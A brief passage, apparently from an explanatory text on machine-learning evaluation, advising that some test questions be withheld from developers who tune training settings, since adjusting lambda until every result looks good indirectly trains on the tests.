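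Some test questions should also be kept from the people who choose the training settings. If developers adjust $\lambda$ until every row of the table looks good, they are indirectly training on those tests too.
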